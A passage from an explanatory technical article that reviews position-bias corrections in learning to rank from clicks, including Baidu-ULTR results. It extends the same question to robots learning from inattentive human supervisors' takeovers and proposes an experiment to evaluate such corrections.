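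The correction then divided each click by the same probability, and the researchers tuned it on further clicks from the same program. Such a test can't detect the problem most likely to matter outside the laboratory, which is that real users don't follow the formula. If they follow the cascade model instead, result C in the earlier example would get 252 clicks from 1,000 people. An engineer who divided by the position-based figure of 0.3 would conclude that 840 people would find C relevant, when the true number is 600.

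Simulations are still useful for finding out how much data a correction needs and how much noise it tolerates, because the researchers know the right answer. Joachims and colleagues also gave their correction the wrong η on purpose, but their simulated users still examined results by rank alone, so this didn't test what happens when the model of examination itself is wrong. In their work on two-tower models, Hager and colleagues warn that a simulated search engine that sorts results by the experts' ratings can create a problem that the correction wouldn't face in practice, because its rankings contain information that the new model's features may lack.

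### A live test

Joachims and colleagues also tested their correction on users of a search engine for scientific articles. They estimated the propensities with a seven-day swap experiment on the first 21 positions, and the lowest was about 0.12. They then trained two rankers on the same 21 days of ordinary clicks, one with inverse propensity weighting and one without.

The engine compared two rankers by *interleaving* their results. It merged them into a single list so that neither ranker had a systematic advantage in position, then checked which ranker's results drew more clicks.

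| Weighted ranker against | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine's hand-tuned ranker | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| The ranker trained on unweighted clicks | 95 | 60 | 102 |

If the weighted and unweighted rankers were equally good, a difference as large as the one in the second row would occur about six times in 1,000. Both had learned from the same clicks with the same algorithm, so the weighting is the likely cause. Interleaving doesn't use the estimated propensities, so the test isn't circular. However, clicks still determined the winner, so a ranker that placed articles with attractive titles above more useful ones could have won. The comparison was also limited to 257 queries on one specialised search engine.

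### Baidu's clicks and its experts' ratings

In 2022, researchers released a far larger dataset from the Chinese search engine Baidu. It contains over 1.2 billion searches with clicks and, separately, almost 400,000 results that experts rated from 0 to 4. The researchers tried four standard corrections, and none did better overall than training on raw clicks.

Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, had reason to doubt those experiments. A random ordering of the rated results scored higher than any of the original rankers. The position-bias figures came from a software library instead of being estimated from Baidu's clicks, and about a fifth of the results were placeholders. Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, estimated the position bias, and trained a new language model to represent queries and results. They then compared rankers on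 6,985 queries, scoring each ranker by the sum of the experts' ratings of its top ten results, with more weight on higher positions.

| How the ranker learns | No correction | Inverse propensity weighting | Best other correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one result at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 | 7.66 |
| From the whole list | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| From pairs of results | 8.23 | – | 8.22 |

Random order scored 6.69. The corrections changed the score by at most about 0.1, while learning from pairs instead of single results raised it by 0.7. BM25, an old formula that scores a result by the query words it contains, reached 9.54 without learning from any clicks. A ranker trained on clicks with BM25 scores as an input did worse than BM25 alone.

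Corrections had a larger effect when Hager and colleagues applied them while training the language model itself, but they did not always help. A two-tower model raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, whereas inverse propensity weighting lowered it to 6.30, worse than random order.

Yet the corrections did help predict clicks. With the researchers' own language model, the prediction error fell from 0.221 to between 0.213 and 0.215 for the rankers that learned from one result at a time. So the corrections had captured a real pattern in where users click, but capturing it brought the rankings little closer to the experts' ratings.

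### Competing explanations

Hager and colleagues estimated position bias on Baidu in four ways and found it strong each time. They take this agreement as a sign that results in the log also changed position enough to separate examination from relevance. That is a little generous, since three of the four methods rely on the same changes of position, which Baidu probably didn't make at random.

De Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, found no evidence that the models confused position with relevance because Baidu's existing ranker was so good. They trained a model to reproduce Baidu's rankings and confirmed that these were much better than random. They then added two proposed remedies to a two-tower model, including the correction for propensity overestimation. The plain two-tower model scored 7.62, the versions with remedies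 scored 7.49 and 7.43, and a ranker with no correction scored 7.46.

De Haan and Hager also trained a ranker on some of the experts' ratings and tested it on the rest. It scored 10.95, even though it had far less training data than the rankers trained on clicks. This could mean that experts and users want different things, or it could be an effect of what the click log leaves out. The clicks cover only the top ten results for each query, while the experts rated results from the top 1,000, so the click data contains few bad results. Only 13 per cent of the rated queries appear in the click data that Hager and colleagues used.

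*Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared rankers trained on clicks with rankers trained on relevance labels from a large language model. The click-trained rankers did better on common queries and made better use of signs of a page's quality and authority, while the label-trained rankers did better on rarer queries and at matching the meaning of a query to a page. Clicks and relevance ratings therefore seem to measure partly different things. But adding clearly irrelevant results to the training data improved the click-trained rankers, so the lack of bad examples matters too.

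### Later gains on the same data

Users may also behave in ways that a correction for position ignores. Mao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank*, corrected for the height and media type of each result as well as its position. They scored 6.41, compared with 6.17 without a correction and 6.24 with the best standard one. However, they built on the language model released with the dataset, and Hager and colleagues scored higher than 6.41 with random order on nearly the same test set. The improvement is therefore weak evidence, because all three rankers did worse than chance. Mao and colleagues also suggest that Baidu may already use position corrections, leaving nothing to gain from another. That would explain why the existing ranker is good, but users would still click more on the top results, so new clicks would still need correcting.

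Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, report a more convincing gain. They noticed that only about 1.2 per cent of Baidu searches with any clicks had more than two clicks, although most of the results shown were relevant. Users apparently stop once they find what they need, so they may examine a good result and still not click on it. The new correction divides each click by both the chance that the user examined that position and the estimated chance that the user would click on anything in that list.

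The researchers trained on 485,342 searches and tested on 5,201 queries with expert ratings. A ranking gets a score of one if its results are in the best possible order.

| Method | Score for the top ten |
|---|---|
| Propensity Ratio Scoring | 0.4085 |
| BM25 | 0.4769 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.4925 |
| No correction | 0.4948 |
| Best earlier correction | 0.5002 |
| New correction | 0.5020 |

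The new correction improved on raw clicks by 1.5 per cent, but an earlier method that uses clicks on neighbouring results achieved three quarters of that gain. Weighting by position alone again did not help. Propensity Ratio Scoring, which had worked on Gmail, did far worse than no correction. It treats missing clicks near the top of the page as likely rejections, but most of Baidu's top results are good. The two remedies that had lowered scores for de Haan and Hager gave small gains here, so that disagreement remains unresolved.

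Differences in method may explain some of the contrast with the 2024 study. Yu and colleagues gave their rankers a strong pre-trained language model's score as an input. They also used 1,446 other expert-rated queries for validation, while Hager and colleagues used expert ratings only for the final test. A modest number of expert ratings may be enough to stop a correction from going wrong.

*RewardRank* (2025) reports a score of 8.42 on the scale Hager and colleagues used, compared with their 8.23 for learning from pairs. But it trains a ranker on whether the user clicked on anything in the list, which changes the goal of training, so the gain doesn't show that correcting for position helped. The score is also well below BM25's 9.54.

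### Simulated supervisors

Many robot experiments have the same circularity as simulated clicks. In Luo and colleagues' simulations of RLIF, the expert took over 95 per cent of the time when the robot's action fell short by more than a fixed threshold, and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. The proof of RLIF's performance assumes the same kind of rule, and the simulations for EIL and MILE similarly favoured those methods.

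This kind of simulated expert checks every step. It misses a fault that lasts three steps about once in 8,000 times, whereas an owner reading a message can miss a fault that lasts a minute. Because the expert's chance of noticing never changes, inverse propensity weighting would multiply every penalty by the same 1.05 and leave the best policy unchanged. These simulations therefore can't show whether a correction for inattention works, because they don't simulate it. The false takeovers are also unrealistic, because at 5 per cent per step the expert would interrupt a flawless run of 100 steps more than 99 per cent of the time.

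Besides trying random takeovers, Luo and colleagues made the simulated expert worse at valuing actions, which lowered RLIF's performance. This tests poor judgement, but someone with excellent judgement can still miss a fault because they are in another room. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not represent real people, and they had a person supervise a real arm on two tasks. As well as fitting the peg, the arm learned to unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success after seven rounds. This shows RLIF can learn from a person who is watching, but they did not compare policies trained with and without a correction for missed faults on either task.

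Tests of takeover models don't fill the gap either. Korkmaz and Bıyık checked how well their model predicts real people's takeovers, but better predictions may not lead to better corrections. On Baidu, predicting clicks better did not clearly improve rankings. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared simulated supervisors with real ones, but they did so to rank whole algorithms, not corrections for unseen faults.

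### The missing robot experiment

An experiment on robots could borrow the strengths of the live search test and avoid some of the ambiguity of the Baidu results:

1. Twenty people supervise a robot that puts plastic crockery on a rack, always with the same policy. In a random half of the episodes, they also have to answer messages. Each half yields 2,000 stretches of 30 seconds.
2. Independent reviewers label a random sample of 400 silent stretches from each half as acceptable or not. They also see clips that end just before a takeover, without knowing which are which.
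3. Engineers train several policies on the distracted half of the log. They change only the correction and keep the network, the type of loss and the amount of training the same, since the type of loss mattered more than the correction on Baidu.
4. Each policy then runs without takeovers in new episodes, and judges who don't know which policy they are watching count faults and completed tasks.

Random review can also estimate attention, but here it mainly provides a standard for grading the corrections. Engineers should use one part of the labelled sample to set up the corrections and keep the rest for grading. With 400 stretches, an estimated fault rate of 7 per cent would have a range of about 5 to 10 per cent.

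The experiment also needs a benchmark policy. Reviewers watch the whole distracted half, about 17 hours, and remove every faulty silent stretch, then engineers train the benchmark on what remains. If it does no better than the uncorrected policy, which treats all silence as approval, the unseen faults did no measurable harm, and the experiment can't show which corrections for silence work. If the uncorrected policy makes a fault in 10 per cent of episodes and the benchmark in 5 per cent, a correction has room to help. Engineers would need about 435 test episodes for each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, while robot studies often use 25.

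Reviewers may be stricter than supervisors, just as Baidu's experts may differ from its users. To check, the researchers could show each supervisor the silent stretches that the reviewers rejected. A supervisor who now says they would have stopped the robot probably missed the fault, while one who still sees nothing wrong has a different standard, although hindsight will make the two cases harder to tell apart. The clips from before takeovers are necessary because takeovers can be mistaken too. When Jiang and colleagues simulated what their tunnel robot would have done if left alone, it did better in one of the four tunnels than it did after people took over. The test episodes should also include situations in which supervisors usually took over, since the silent data will contain few of them.

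Each way of handling silence or takeovers then makes a claim that the experiment can check:

| Method | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence as approval | It does as well as the benchmark | The robot repeats faults that reviewers found in silent stretches |
| Discarding silence | Fewer faults than with silence as approval | As many faults, or fewer completed tasks |
| Inverse propensity weighting of takeovers | The weighted total matches the reviewers' fault count, and the policy makes fewer faults | The total is wrong, especially for quiet faults, or the policy doesn't improve |
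| Affine correction | Its total is closer to the reviewers' count than plain weighting gets | It is no closer, or it swings widely between supervisors |
| Weighting silence by attention | Fewer faults than with the same weights in shuffled order | Shuffled weights work equally well |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | It gives higher fault probabilities to the silent stretches that reviewers rejected, and the policy makes fewer faults | Its probabilities don't separate good stretches from bad |
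| Comparing the robot's action with the human's | Fewer faults than from imitating the same takeovers | No fewer faults, or lost skills |

The shuffled weights serve as a control. Weighting silence by attention reduces the total influence of the silent stretches, which might help even if the weights fall on the wrong stretches. Shuffling keeps that total influence the same but removes the information about attention.

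A correction could also pass only half of its test. If weighted takeovers match the reviewers' count but the new policy is no better, engineers could still use the weighting to monitor how often the robot fails. A correction that only improves predictions of the next takeover should get no credit, because a model can learn when a distracted owner will step in without learning what that owner would have objected to.
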